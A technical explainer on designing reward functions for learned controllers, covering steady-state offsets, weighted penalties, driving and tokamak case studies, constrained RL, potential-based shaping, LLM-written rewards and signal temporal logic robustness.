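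A steady offset incurs a large penalty because the sum keeps growing. If the car stayed 0.27 m from the safe gap from step 125 onwards, the first version would add about 73 points over the run, compared with 0.065 from the ordinary squared term. The penalty is still a square, so it is flat at zero, but it is roughly a thousand times larger. The offset fell to 0.0073 m with the first version and 0.0092 m with the second, and the jerk fluctuated only slightly. A plain squared penalty with a much larger weight after step 125 might have worked as well, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

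The returns in the table are comparable only between rows that use the same reward. The learner's −9.24 can be compared with the optimiser's −9.12, but −20.30 is on a different scale. For the integral rows, the paper does not specify whether the returns include the added penalty. Under the first version, a constant offset of 0.0073 m from step 125 would lower the return by about 0.05 points, which is nearly the whole difference between −9.24 and −9.30. If the returns include the penalty, the rest of the controller's return may be almost unchanged, and if they do not, it did slightly worse on the original squared reward. In both cases, a designer choosing by return would pick the controller with the offset 37 times as large.

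The learner's state contained the gap error, the difference in speed and the car's acceleration, but not the accumulated error or a clock. The integral reward therefore breaks the Markov condition, although training still worked in these two tasks. The reward in *Model-assisted Reinforcement Learning of a Quadrotor*, a 2023 paper on drone control, also includes an accumulated error, but the weight of each error in the sum shrinks over time. Without that decay, the control oscillated too much, as it would under a pure integral controller.

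### Offsets that come from an effort penalty

Suppose that holding the output at $y$ requires a constant command $u = y$, as when a heater has to replace the heat an oven loses. With a reference of 1 and an effort penalty of weight $\rho$, the steady cost per sample is

$$(1-u)^2 + \rho u^2$$

The penalty is smallest at $u = 1/(1+\rho)$, which leaves an offset of $\rho/(1+\rho)$. With $\rho = 0.1$ the offset is 0.09, outside the six-trace specification's 0.05 band. This offset is a residual failure because the policy with the highest return has it.

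The squared error is also nearly flat close to the reference, so a slightly smaller command there reduces effort noticeably and adds almost no tracking penalty. Any positive $\rho$ therefore leaves an offset. With absolute penalties, $|1-u| + \rho|u|$, the best command is exactly 1 when $\rho$ is below 1 and 0, meaning no control action, when $\rho$ is above 1.

Both experiments avoided this trade-off. Following a car at constant speed needs no acceleration, so the effort penalty in Wang and colleagues' cruise-control task vanishes once the gap is right. The robot arm does need a voltage to stay horizontal, so Engel and Babuška left out the effort penalty. A designer who needs an effort penalty can instead penalise changes in the command, which also vanish once the output is steady, or accept the offset. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that legged robots tolerate bounded periodic errors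 in return for softer impacts and lower energy use.

### Offsets that come from missing memory

*Physical AI* gives the example of a robot climbing a slope under proportional control. The robot needs a constant force to balance gravity, but the controller produces force only in proportion to the speed error, so the robot climbs slightly too slowly for as long as the slope lasts.

A neural network can learn to produce a force at zero error, so a robot it controls could climb one particular slope at the right speed. But if the slope varies between runs and the robot cannot measure it, the same measurements require different forces on different slopes. No policy that uses only the current measurements can then hold the right speed on every slope, whatever reward it was trained with.

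*Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) analyzes a related case in which velocity is hidden. An object moves along a line, the command sets its acceleration, and the reward is minus the squared position. If the policy receives both the position $q$ and the velocity $v$, learning moves the command towards $-q-2v$, which brings the object to zero two steps later. If it receives only the position, it must give the same command whether the object is moving towards zero or away from it. Learning then leads to an average of the commands needed at that position, with a mean squared error of four times the variance of the velocity there. The reward is still higher for better trajectories, but a policy that receives only the position cannot produce them.

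A designer with a model of the plant can separate the causes of an offset by running a numerical optimiser on the same reward, as Wang and colleagues did. If the optimum also has an offset, the reward causes it, and an effort penalty is the first thing to check. If only the learned controller has an offset, the designer can vary the load. An offset that changes with the load suggests that the controller lacks information about the load.

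### Building the integral into the controller

Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, changed the controller itself. Their network produces two numbers for each command. The first goes straight to the plant, while the second goes into a running sum, and the command is the first number plus the scaled sum:

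$$u_k = u_{k,P} + T_I \sum_{i=0}^{k} u_{i,I}$$

The sum can hold a constant command while both network outputs are zero. When the command reaches the actuator's limit, a correction reduces the sum. Without the correction, the sum could keep growing while the actuator stayed at its limit, and the controller would take a long time to recover.

They tested the method in simulation on two plants. One was an inverter that had to supply a steady alternating voltage while the electrical load changed at random. The other was an electric motor whose currents had to follow changing references. For each plant they trained 550 controllers with the running sum and 550 without it, and compared the best of each kind with a conventional proportional-integral (PI) controller. The steady-state test used 20 constant loads or references and left out the transient after each change. The score is the average square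 root of the error, with each error expressed as a fraction of the plant's limit.

| Plant | Learner without sum | Learner with sum | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Motor | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

Weber and colleagues claim a reduction in steady-state error of up to 52%. Their own figures give reductions in the score of 48% for the inverter and 62% for the motor. The 52% matches the share of the inverter's score that remained, and the 38% they report for the motor is also the remaining share. Because the score uses square roots, the errors themselves fell further, by about 73% and 85% if they were constant.

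Both kinds of learner had a reward based on the square root of the error, which is steepest at zero error. The learner without the sum still left an offset, so a steep penalty alone did not remove the offset on these plants. Weber and colleagues attribute such offsets to limited training time and to the approximations in the network.

The learned integrator was still far less accurate than the PI controller on the motor, probably because a PI controller accumulates the error itself, whereas Weber and colleagues' design accumulates the network's second output and can settle wherever that output is zero. They point out that they had tuned the training settings for the inverter, not the motor. The extra output also made training less reliable. On the motor, the median controller with the integrator did slightly worse than the median without it, and the improvement appeared only among the best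 controllers.

Another option is to accumulate the true error and give it to the network as an input. Schindler, Broghammer and colleagues did this for motor currents in *Steady-State Error Reduction of Reinforcement Learning based Indirect Current Control* (2024). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani included the accumulated error in both the state and a squared cost, and trained four learning algorithms on it. All four had a steady-state error of 0.00, rounded to two decimals, in undisturbed tests on a simulated chemical reactor and on two masses joined by a spring. It is unclear how much the accumulated error contributed, because they did not train the same algorithms without it. Xing, Ma and colleagues made that comparison on a simulated fusion device in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*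 (2026). Adding an integral term to the learned controller cut its time-weighted tracking error by 78%.

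## Combining several penalties into one reward

When a trained controller shows a fault that its reward does not penalise, the usual repair is to add a penalty for that fault. After a few repairs, the reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = -(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_n c_n)$$

Each cost $c_i$ measures one kind of fault over the run, and its weight $w_i$ sets how much the fault counts.

In the six-trace example, squared error alone ranks C first and B second, although C overshoots and B stays too low. The designer could add two costs. One is the height of the peak above the permitted 1.1, which is 0.1 for C. The other adds up, from $t=4$ onwards, the amount by which the error exceeds the permitted 0.05, which comes to 0.14 for B. D then scores higher than C if the overshoot weight is above 2.525, and higher than B if the offset weight is above about 1.74. Weights of 3 and 2 give these returns:

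| Trace | Correct? | Squared error | Overshoot penalty | Offset penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | −11 | 0 | −13.3 | −24.3 |
| B | No | −1.049 | 0 | −0.28 | −1.329 |
| C | No | −1.040 | −0.3 | 0 | −1.340 |
| D | Yes | −1.2925 | 0 | 0 | −1.2925 |
| E | Yes | −1.3037 | 0 | 0 | −1.3037 |
| F | Yes | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

A perfect learner would now produce D, so the repair works. But F, which is correct, still ranks below B and C, and the weights suit only these six traces. If the plant also allowed a version of C that peaks at 1.15, that version's return would be −1.1725, higher than D's. The overshoot weight would have to exceed 5.4 to rank D above it, or 28 if the peak were 1.11. A fixed penalty of 0.3 for any peak above 1.1 would cover all these cases, but it would be the same for a peak of 1.12 as for one of 1.5, so it would not help a learner reduce a large overshoot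 step by step.

### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the return stays the same if $c_1$ rises by $\Delta$ and $c_2$ falls by $(w_1/w_2)\,\Delta$. The ratio of the weights therefore sets how large a reduction in one fault makes up for an increase in another. With the weights above, a peak 0.1 over the limit raises the return if it lowers the squared error by more than 0.3. The designer may have chosen 3 only because it put D first, but the learner will apply the same ratio to every trace the plant can produce.

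The trade-off between penalties also depends on their units. A weight of 1 on an error in metres has the same effect as a weight of 0.001 on that error in millimetres, so weights that look balanced may not be.

Trading one penalty against another can be acceptable. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes outcomes that people care about, such as fuel use and collisions, from behaviour that usually goes with good outcomes, such as staying in the middle of the lane. If the weights are right, using more fuel to reduce collisions makes the drive better overall. Rewarding lane position can make the drive worse, because a car may need to leave the middle of the lane to avoid a pedestrian.

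### What driving rewards imply about crashes

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied 10 in detail, mostly with help from their authors. One reward came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress along the route and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 points if it moves fully onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues give collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and the car loses only 0.00002 points for maximum damage, the same as for losing 0.02 millimetres of progress.

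A crash also ends the run, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route. That makes crashing worse than arriving, but not worse than staying parked. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 1,003 for a successful drive, 501 for a drive that crashes halfway and 0 for a car that never moves. They could compare nine of the ten rewards this way, and seven gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

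For the other two, they calculated how much crash risk the reward tolerates. If $p$ is the share of drives that succeed and the rest crash halfway, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One reward, for crossing an intersection, gave −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. The estimated returns are −1 for waiting until time runs out, 0.8 for a successful crossing and −10.1 for a crash. Driving and waiting therefore have equal expected returns when about 83% of attempts succeed, which is one crash for every five successful crossings, or one every 0.11 km. The other, stricter reward broke even at about one collision per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues put at roughly 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

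These figures rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The designers may also have had a reason for small collision penalties. If the penalty is large, a learner that still drives badly can find that standing still is its best option and never practise driving. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

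The two comparisons belong to a list of eight sanity checks. Two more reveal definite flaws: bonuses for recommended behaviour that have no guarantee of safety, and loopholes that trained policies exploit. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly rewarded recommended behaviour, and none of the eight that Knox and colleagues studied in detail discussed a guarantee. The other four checks look for warning signs: the reward omits an outcome that matters, counts an outcome twice, was designed by trial and error, or is published without details such as the discount factor and the conditions that end a run.

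Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the exchange rates between them are at least explicit. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. But for some outcomes, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, it isn't even clear what to measure.

### Making the worst component dominate

A designer can also replace the sum with a formula in which a good score on one component does little to offset a bad score on another. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) uses such a reward. A tokamak is a fusion device that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. The controller reads 92 sensors and sends voltage commands to 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. It has to keep several quantities at their target values, including the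 plasma's current and boundary shape. Some tasks also specify the positions of X-points, where the radial and vertical parts of the magnetic field are both zero.

The reward first turns each error $x$ into a score between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a "good" error, which scores 1, and a "bad" error, which scores 0.1:

$$q(x) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1+19^{\,s}}\right), \qquad s = \frac{x-\text{good}}{\text{bad}-\text{good}}$$

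(The paper prints the scaling with its two ends swapped, but its text defines good and bad this way.) The scores have no units, so the designer can compare a current with a distance. But the good and bad values also determine how the quantities trade off against each other, because they set how much each quantity must improve to gain a tenth of a point.

The scores $q_1, \dots, q_n$ then go into a weighted SmoothMax:

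$$S = \frac{v_1 q_1 + \dots + v_n q_n}{v_1 + \dots + v_n}, \qquad v_i = w_i\,e^{\alpha q_i}$$

The designer chooses the weights $w_i$, and the exponential factor adjusts each of them according to its score. With $\alpha = 0$ this is an ordinary weighted average. With $\alpha$ well below zero, low scores receive most of the weight, and $S$ is close to the worst score. Despite its name, the function then works as a soft minimum, a device that also appears in rewards from signal temporal logic. Two equally weighted components show the difference:

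| Scores | Average | SmoothMax with $\alpha = -5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.328 |
| 1.0 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.321 |
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.438 |

The average rises by the same amount whichever component improves. SmoothMax rises by 0.11 if the worse component improves. If the better one improves, SmoothMax falls slightly, while a true minimum would stay at 0.3. SmoothMax falls whenever the improving score is more than $1/|\alpha|$ above the combined value, because raising that score shrinks its own weight.

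SmoothMax limits how much a good score on one component can offset a bad score on another at the same moment, but the learner still adds up rewards over time. The reward from a faster rise can therefore outweigh the penalty for a brief overshoot, as in trace C.

### Simulation and experiment on the tokamak

Tracey and colleagues tested different good and bad values for the shape error. Their baseline used a good value of 0.005 and a bad value of 0.05, and a narrower setting used 0 and 0.025. Under the baseline, an error of 0.005 receives the full score, so the learner gains nothing by reducing it. Under the narrower setting, the same error scores 0.71, so reducing it still raises the score. But the narrower setting gives almost no guidance to a controller that starts far from its target, because an error of 0.05 scores less than 0.01, compared with 0.1 under the baseline.

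In a simple task, where the plasma started close to the required shape, the narrow setting reduced the average shape error in simulation from 0.57 to 0.20 cm over five training runs, the 65% reduction that the paper highlights. Starting with a wide setting and gradually tightening it gave 0.49 cm, no clear improvement on the baseline. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the learner's estimates of future reward did not adjust fast enough as the reward changed.

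A harder task required the controller to create two X-points and bring them together. Here the narrow setting applied to the X-point error.

| Training | Current error (%) | Shape error (cm) | X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| Baseline, then more training on the same reward | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Baseline, then training on the narrow reward | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
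| Narrow reward from the start | 6.14 | 4.54 | 1.20 |

Switching to the narrow reward after the baseline training cut the X-point error by 57%, far more than extra training alone did. The other two errors were somewhat larger than with extra training alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. Using the narrow reward from the start usually failed. The controller rarely found the right location for the second X-point, and because the worst score dominated the reward, progress on the other components barely raised it.

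These experiments changed the scaling of the scores but not the method of combining them. They are good evidence that scaling matters, but they do not show that SmoothMax works better than a weighted sum.

Tracey and colleagues then ran controllers on TCV, a real tokamak in Lausanne. For the simple task, the shape errors were as follows, with one experiment per controller on the real machine:

| Controller | Simulation (cm) | TCV (cm) |
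|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| New training code, baseline reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| New training code, narrow reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

The narrow reward halved the error in simulation, but on the machine it gave a larger error than the baseline reward. This may be because the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range the simulator covered in training.

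In the X-point task, the new controller reduced the X-point error on TCV to 1.74 cm, from 3.66 cm in an earlier experiment. That is a 52% reduction, although the paper's text gives 59.7%. The new training code may account for part of the improvement. The controller also lost the plasma about 0.58 seconds after taking over, when vertical oscillations grew out of control. The error figure covers only the time before that, so it leaves out the most serious failure of the run.

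For the steady offset in the plasma current, Tracey and colleagues left the reward alone and gave the network another input, the average current error so far:

$$\bar e_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i$$

In simulation, this change considerably reduced the offset in all three training runs, but the shape error rose slightly. The paper reports no separate test of the change on the tokamak.

### Tuning by trial and error

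Designers usually choose penalty weights by trial and error, training a controller, watching what it does and adjusting the reward. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward. They then tested how well it works.

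The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it becomes thirsty at random, and it cannot eat while thirsty. Its true score is the number of time steps, out of 200, in which it is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score the agents achieved. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. Most comparisons between learning algorithms, on a set of 107 rewards, gave similarly weak correlations. A reward tuned with one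 algorithm may therefore do badly with another.

In the second part of the study, 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The available algorithms could all learn from the true score directly, but 97% of participants added rewards for other things. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward, and for 53% of participants that policy failed to achieve the best true score in at least one grid layout. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with some standard algorithm.

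Most of the invalid rewards came from participants rating how good each situation was and forgetting that the agent adds up rewards over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these sensible-looking ratings is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step.

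The study covers only one artificial task, and participants had little time. But there is little reason to expect designers to do better with real controllers, whose rewards usually have more terms and no agreed true score to check them against.

### Constraints with learned weights

Some of the costs in a weighted sum stand for limits. In the six-trace example, the designer wants the peak to stay below 1.1, however much speed a higher peak would gain. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the limit and the algorithm sets the weight. The task is to maximise the expected return $J_R(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ while keeping each expected cost $J_k(\pi)$ at or below a threshold $d_k$.

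A common method gives each constraint a weight $\lambda_k$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \left[ J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k \big(J_k(\pi) - d_k\big) \right]$$

The learner improves the policy for the current multipliers, and the algorithm then updates each multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k(\pi) - d_k)\big)$$

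The multiplier grows as long as the policy breaks the constraint, and shrinks when there is room to spare.

In the six-trace example, we can keep the squared-error reward and set a threshold of zero for both added costs. With both multipliers at zero, the learner picks C, so the overshoot multiplier rises. Soon B has the highest return, and the offset multiplier rises too. The learner keeps switching between B and C until the multipliers pass 2.525 and about 1.74, and then it picks D. The algorithm thus finds the weights that the designer would otherwise have to work out by hand. If the plant also allowed the version of C with a peak of 1.15, the overshoot multiplier would continue to 5.4.

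Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed how quickly searching for penalty weights by hand becomes impractical. An agent in a video-game arena had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. Only 2 of the 49 combinations for the first two requirements produced a policy that met both and still did well at reaching the goal, and none of the 343 combinations for all three requirements produced a policy that met them all and did well at the goal.

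In Roy and colleagues' constrained version, each cost is 1 when the agent shows some behaviour and 0 otherwise, so the threshold is the share of time the designer will accept that behaviour. A constraint that takes long to satisfy can drive its multiplier so high that learning becomes unstable, so they rescale the multipliers to add up to at most 1. With many constraints, this can leave almost no weight for the main task, so they propose making success at the task a constraint as well. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a paper on robots, sets the ordinary reward to zero, so the agent learns from the constraints alone.

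The limits apply to averages, so a policy that spends every hundredth run entirely on lava meets a 1% limit just as well as one that touches lava briefly in every run. That difference may matter a great deal for a collision limit. Constraints also don't cover requirements the designer forgot.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add terms to speed up learning, such as a bonus for moving the output closer to the reference. Such a bonus can introduce oscillation. If the reference is 1 and the controller earns 0.1 whenever the output moves from 0.9 to 1, but loses nothing when the output moves back, it can collect the bonus repeatedly by moving the output back and forth.

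Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form, and showed how to avoid them. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds to each reward

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

A move towards states with higher potential then earns a bonus, and the move back loses it again, apart from the effect of discounting. Over a run of $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

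$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. In an endless run with discounting, the last term also vanishes if the potential is bounded. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so the remaining term changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not affect which policies are best.

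In the six-trace example, the designer could use $\Phi = -|1-y|$, set it to zero at the end of the run, and leave out discounting. Every trace starts at $y=0$ and so gains 1 point. D rises from −1.2925 to −0.2925, but C rises from −1.040 to −0.040 and still scores higher.

Potential-based shaping therefore cannot repair a wrong objective. A residual failure is one that a policy with the highest return could commit, and shaping doesn't change which policies have the highest return. It may still help with faults in learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding the shaping reward affects learning in the same way as changing the initial estimates of future reward, so a designer can use shaping to give the learner a better first guess.

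*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any added reward that is not potential-based can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the plant. Potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged, so a penalty meant to correct the objective cannot be potential-based and has no such guarantee.

### Rewards written by language models

Some researchers now ask a language model to write the reward as program code. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this goes wrong. Most of its tasks were set in small grid worlds, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Others used simulated robot arms and running robots.

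Two faults were common. In one, called reward flooding, the agent collects so much from the added bonuses that it never needs to finish the task. In the other, the language model misinterpreted the simulator's data. A reward written in a single attempt could lower performance. In one of the easier key-and-door tasks, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time with the plain reward for reaching the goal, but only 85.3% with the generated one. In a larger version of that task, results depended almost entirely on which reward the model happened to write, and very little on the random seed used in training.

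Wang, Tang and colleagues then trained each agent briefly, checked for signs of known faults and asked the language model to revise its code. In the larger key-and-door task, the success rate rose to 97.6%, compared with 2.3% for the plain reward. However, much of the gain came from listing typical faults in the prompt. When the prompt included that list from the start, the revisions showed no statistically reliable benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models.

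The method worked less well for continuous control. One of its checks flags a high return combined with a low success rate, but the running robots had no definition of success apart from their reward, so the check raised false alarms. Wang, Tang and colleagues replaced it with one that followed the trend in the return. This removed a cause of the false alarms but did not reliably produce better controllers.

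## Signal temporal logic robustness and what it measures

A weighted sum ranks traces correctly only if the designer finds the right weights, and weights that suit six traces may fail on a seventh. With signal temporal logic (STL), the designer instead writes a formula that specifies which traces are correct. Fixed rules then compute a single number, the robustness, from the formula and a trace. The robustness is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it.

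### Predicates, operators and time intervals

The smallest part of a formula is a predicate, a condition on the signals at one moment, in the form $f(x) \ge 0$. "The output is at most 1.1" becomes $1.1 - y \ge 0$. Larger formulas combine predicates with "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and three temporal operators. Each temporal operator has a time interval, which counts from the present moment:

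- $G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") requires $\varphi$ to hold at every moment between $a$ and $b$ from now.
- $F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") requires $\varphi$ to hold at some moment between $a$ and $b$ from now.
- $\varphi\, U_{[a,b]}\, \psi$ ("until") requires $\psi$ to hold at some moment between $a$ and $b$ from now, and $\varphi$ to hold at every moment before that.

*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) builds formulas from only predicates, "not", "and" and "until", and the other operators follow from these. For example, "eventually $\varphi$" is "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" is "not eventually not $\varphi$".

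Operators can be nested. The steady-state requirement for the steam condenser in Song and colleagues' benchmark, with pressure $p$ and reference $p_{\text{ref}}$, is

$$F_{[30,35]}\; G_{[0,4]}\; \big(0.4 - |p - p_{\text{ref}}| \ge 0\big)$$

The inner interval is measured from whichever moment satisfies the outer operator, so the four good seconds may start at any time from second 30 to second 35. The recovery requirement for the engine becomes $G\,F_{[0,1]}\,(0.1 - |a| \ge 0)$, where $a$ is the relative deviation of the air-to-fuel ratio. At every moment, the ratio must either be inside its range or return to it within one second.

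Convergence has no formula in this kind of logic. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give the example of the signal $e^{-t}$, which approaches 0 but never satisfies "eventually at most 0". A designer who wants the output to converge to its reference has to choose a band and a deadline. The specification in the six-trace example already has both:

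$$\varphi = G_{[0,10]}\,(1.1 - y \ge 0)\ \wedge\ G_{[4,10]}\,(0.05 - |1-y| \ge 0)$$

### From a verdict to a number

Fainekos and Pappas worked with metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. They defined the distance between two traces as the largest gap between them at any moment. The robustness degree of a trace is then its distance from the nearest traces with the opposite verdict, with a minus sign if the trace violates the formula. For continuous signals there is generally no way to compute this distance directly, so they approximated it with a recursive rule. Donzé and Maler restated the rule for STL. It scores each predicate by the value of its function and then works upwards through the formula:

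$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x) \ge 0,\ t) &= f(x_t) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\ t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\ t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t)\big) \\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
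\rho(\varphi\, U_{[a,b]}\, \psi,\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\psi,t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t')} \rho(\varphi,t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

The robustness of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' robustness, because the whole conjunction fails if any part fails. "Always" is an "and" over every moment in its interval, and "eventually" is an "or" over those moments.

The sign of the result shows whether the requirement is satisfied, because each step keeps the two matched. A minimum is positive only if every term is positive, a maximum is positive if at least one term is, and "not" reverses the sign. A result of zero is ambiguous because an output of exactly 1.1 scores 0 for both "at most 1.1" and "below 1.1", but satisfies only the first. Fainekos and Pappas therefore leave zero undecided, while Donzé and Maler count it as satisfied.

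The size of the score also gives a margin for noise. If a trace scores 0.05, every trace that stays less than 0.05 away from it also satisfies the specification, so noise that moves the output by less than 0.05 cannot cause a violation on its own.

The recursive rule can underestimate this safety margin. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that stays at 0 and the formula "always (between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1)". The signal could move by 2 in either direction before violating the formula, but the rule gives 1 because it scores each half of the "or" separately. They prove that the rule is exact for satisfied formulas that contain only "and" and "always", such as the step-response formula.

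### Scores of the six traces

A trace's score on the overshoot part of the formula is the smallest value of $1.1 - y$ over the whole run. Its score on the settling part is the smallest value of $0.05 - |1-y|$ from $t=4$ onwards. The robustness is the smaller of the two scores.

| Trace | Correct? | Overshoot part | Settling part | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 1.10 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
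| B | No | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| C | No | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| D | Yes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E | Yes | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| F | Yes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Every correct trace now scores above every incorrect one, which none of the overshoot, squared-error and absolute-error rewards achieved. The designer did not have to choose any weights to get this ordering, and it would still hold if the plant allowed more traces. For example, a version of C with a peak of 1.11 would score −0.01, still below E.

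The scores apply only to the samples, so the output could leave the permitted band between them. E's samples alternate between 1.04 and 0.96. A smooth oscillation around 1 with an amplitude of 0.057 and a period of two seconds would produce the same samples if the sensor always recorded it midway in time between crossing 1 and reaching a peak or trough, and it would leave the band twice in every cycle. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which sampled scores carry over to the continuous signal. The main condition is that the signal cannot move further between samples than its robustness allows.

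### Only the worst moment counts

D and F tie at 0.05, although D climbs steadily and F does nothing for three seconds. The formula allows the delay, so the tie is partly the designer's choice. Adding the requirement $G_{[2,10]}(y - 0.7 \ge 0)$ would leave D at 0.05 and reduce F to −0.70.

But the tie also comes from the minimum, which depends only on the worst moment. Suppose a trace reached the reference at $t=4$, stayed there until $t=9$ and fell back to 0 at $t=10$. It would score −0.95, the same as A, which never leaves 0, so a controller that had learned almost the whole task would get no credit for it. The minimum also doesn't measure how long a violation lasts. B misses its band at all seven samples and C breaks its limit only once, but B scores higher because it misses by only 0.02.

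*Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) uses "locality" for the robustness score's dependence on a single moment and "masking" for its dependence on a single part of the formula. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) discusses masking as "shadowing". If several requirements tie for the lowest score, improving one does not raise the overall score until the others improve too, so a learner that tries small changes cannot tell which changes help.

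### Predicates in different units

The robustness of conditions joined by "and" is the smallest of their margins, regardless of units. Suppose a car is 5 m further from the car in front than it has to be and drives 3 m/s below the speed limit. The robustness of "safe gap and legal speed" is 3, the speed margin. If the designer measures speed in km/h, the speed margin becomes 10.8, so the robustness is 5, the gap margin.

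Multiplying a predicate by a positive constant never changes its sign, so the verdict stays the same, but it can change the ranking among correct traces or among incorrect ones. If the designer of the six-trace example measured settling error in percent and overshoot in the original units, B would score −2 and C −0.1, so C would now rank above B. D would score 0.1, its overshoot margin, because its settling margin would have grown to 5.

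A common remedy is to divide each margin by a typical or permitted size. Dividing the overshoot margin by 0.1 and the settling margin by 0.05 gives scores of 1 for D and F, 0.2 for E, −0.4 for B, −1 for C and −19 for A. The designer still chooses how much each fault counts, as with weights, but a bad choice can no longer put an incorrect trace above a correct one.

Rescaling the predicates also changes what the safety margin means. Donzé and Maler's guarantee covers changes in the value of each predicate function, not changes in the sensor reading. After rescaling, a robustness of 1 means that the specification still holds if each margin shrinks by less than its own permitted size.

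### Averages over many runs

Robustness scores one trace, but a learner usually maximises an average over many runs, and the sign guarantee does not extend to averages.

Suppose one policy yields D in 90% of runs and C in the other 10%. Its mean robustness is $0.9 \times 0.05 - 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.035$. A second policy always yields E, for a mean of 0.01. The first policy has the higher mean, although it violates the specification in one run out of ten and the second never does. Its mean would still be higher if it failed in 26% of runs.

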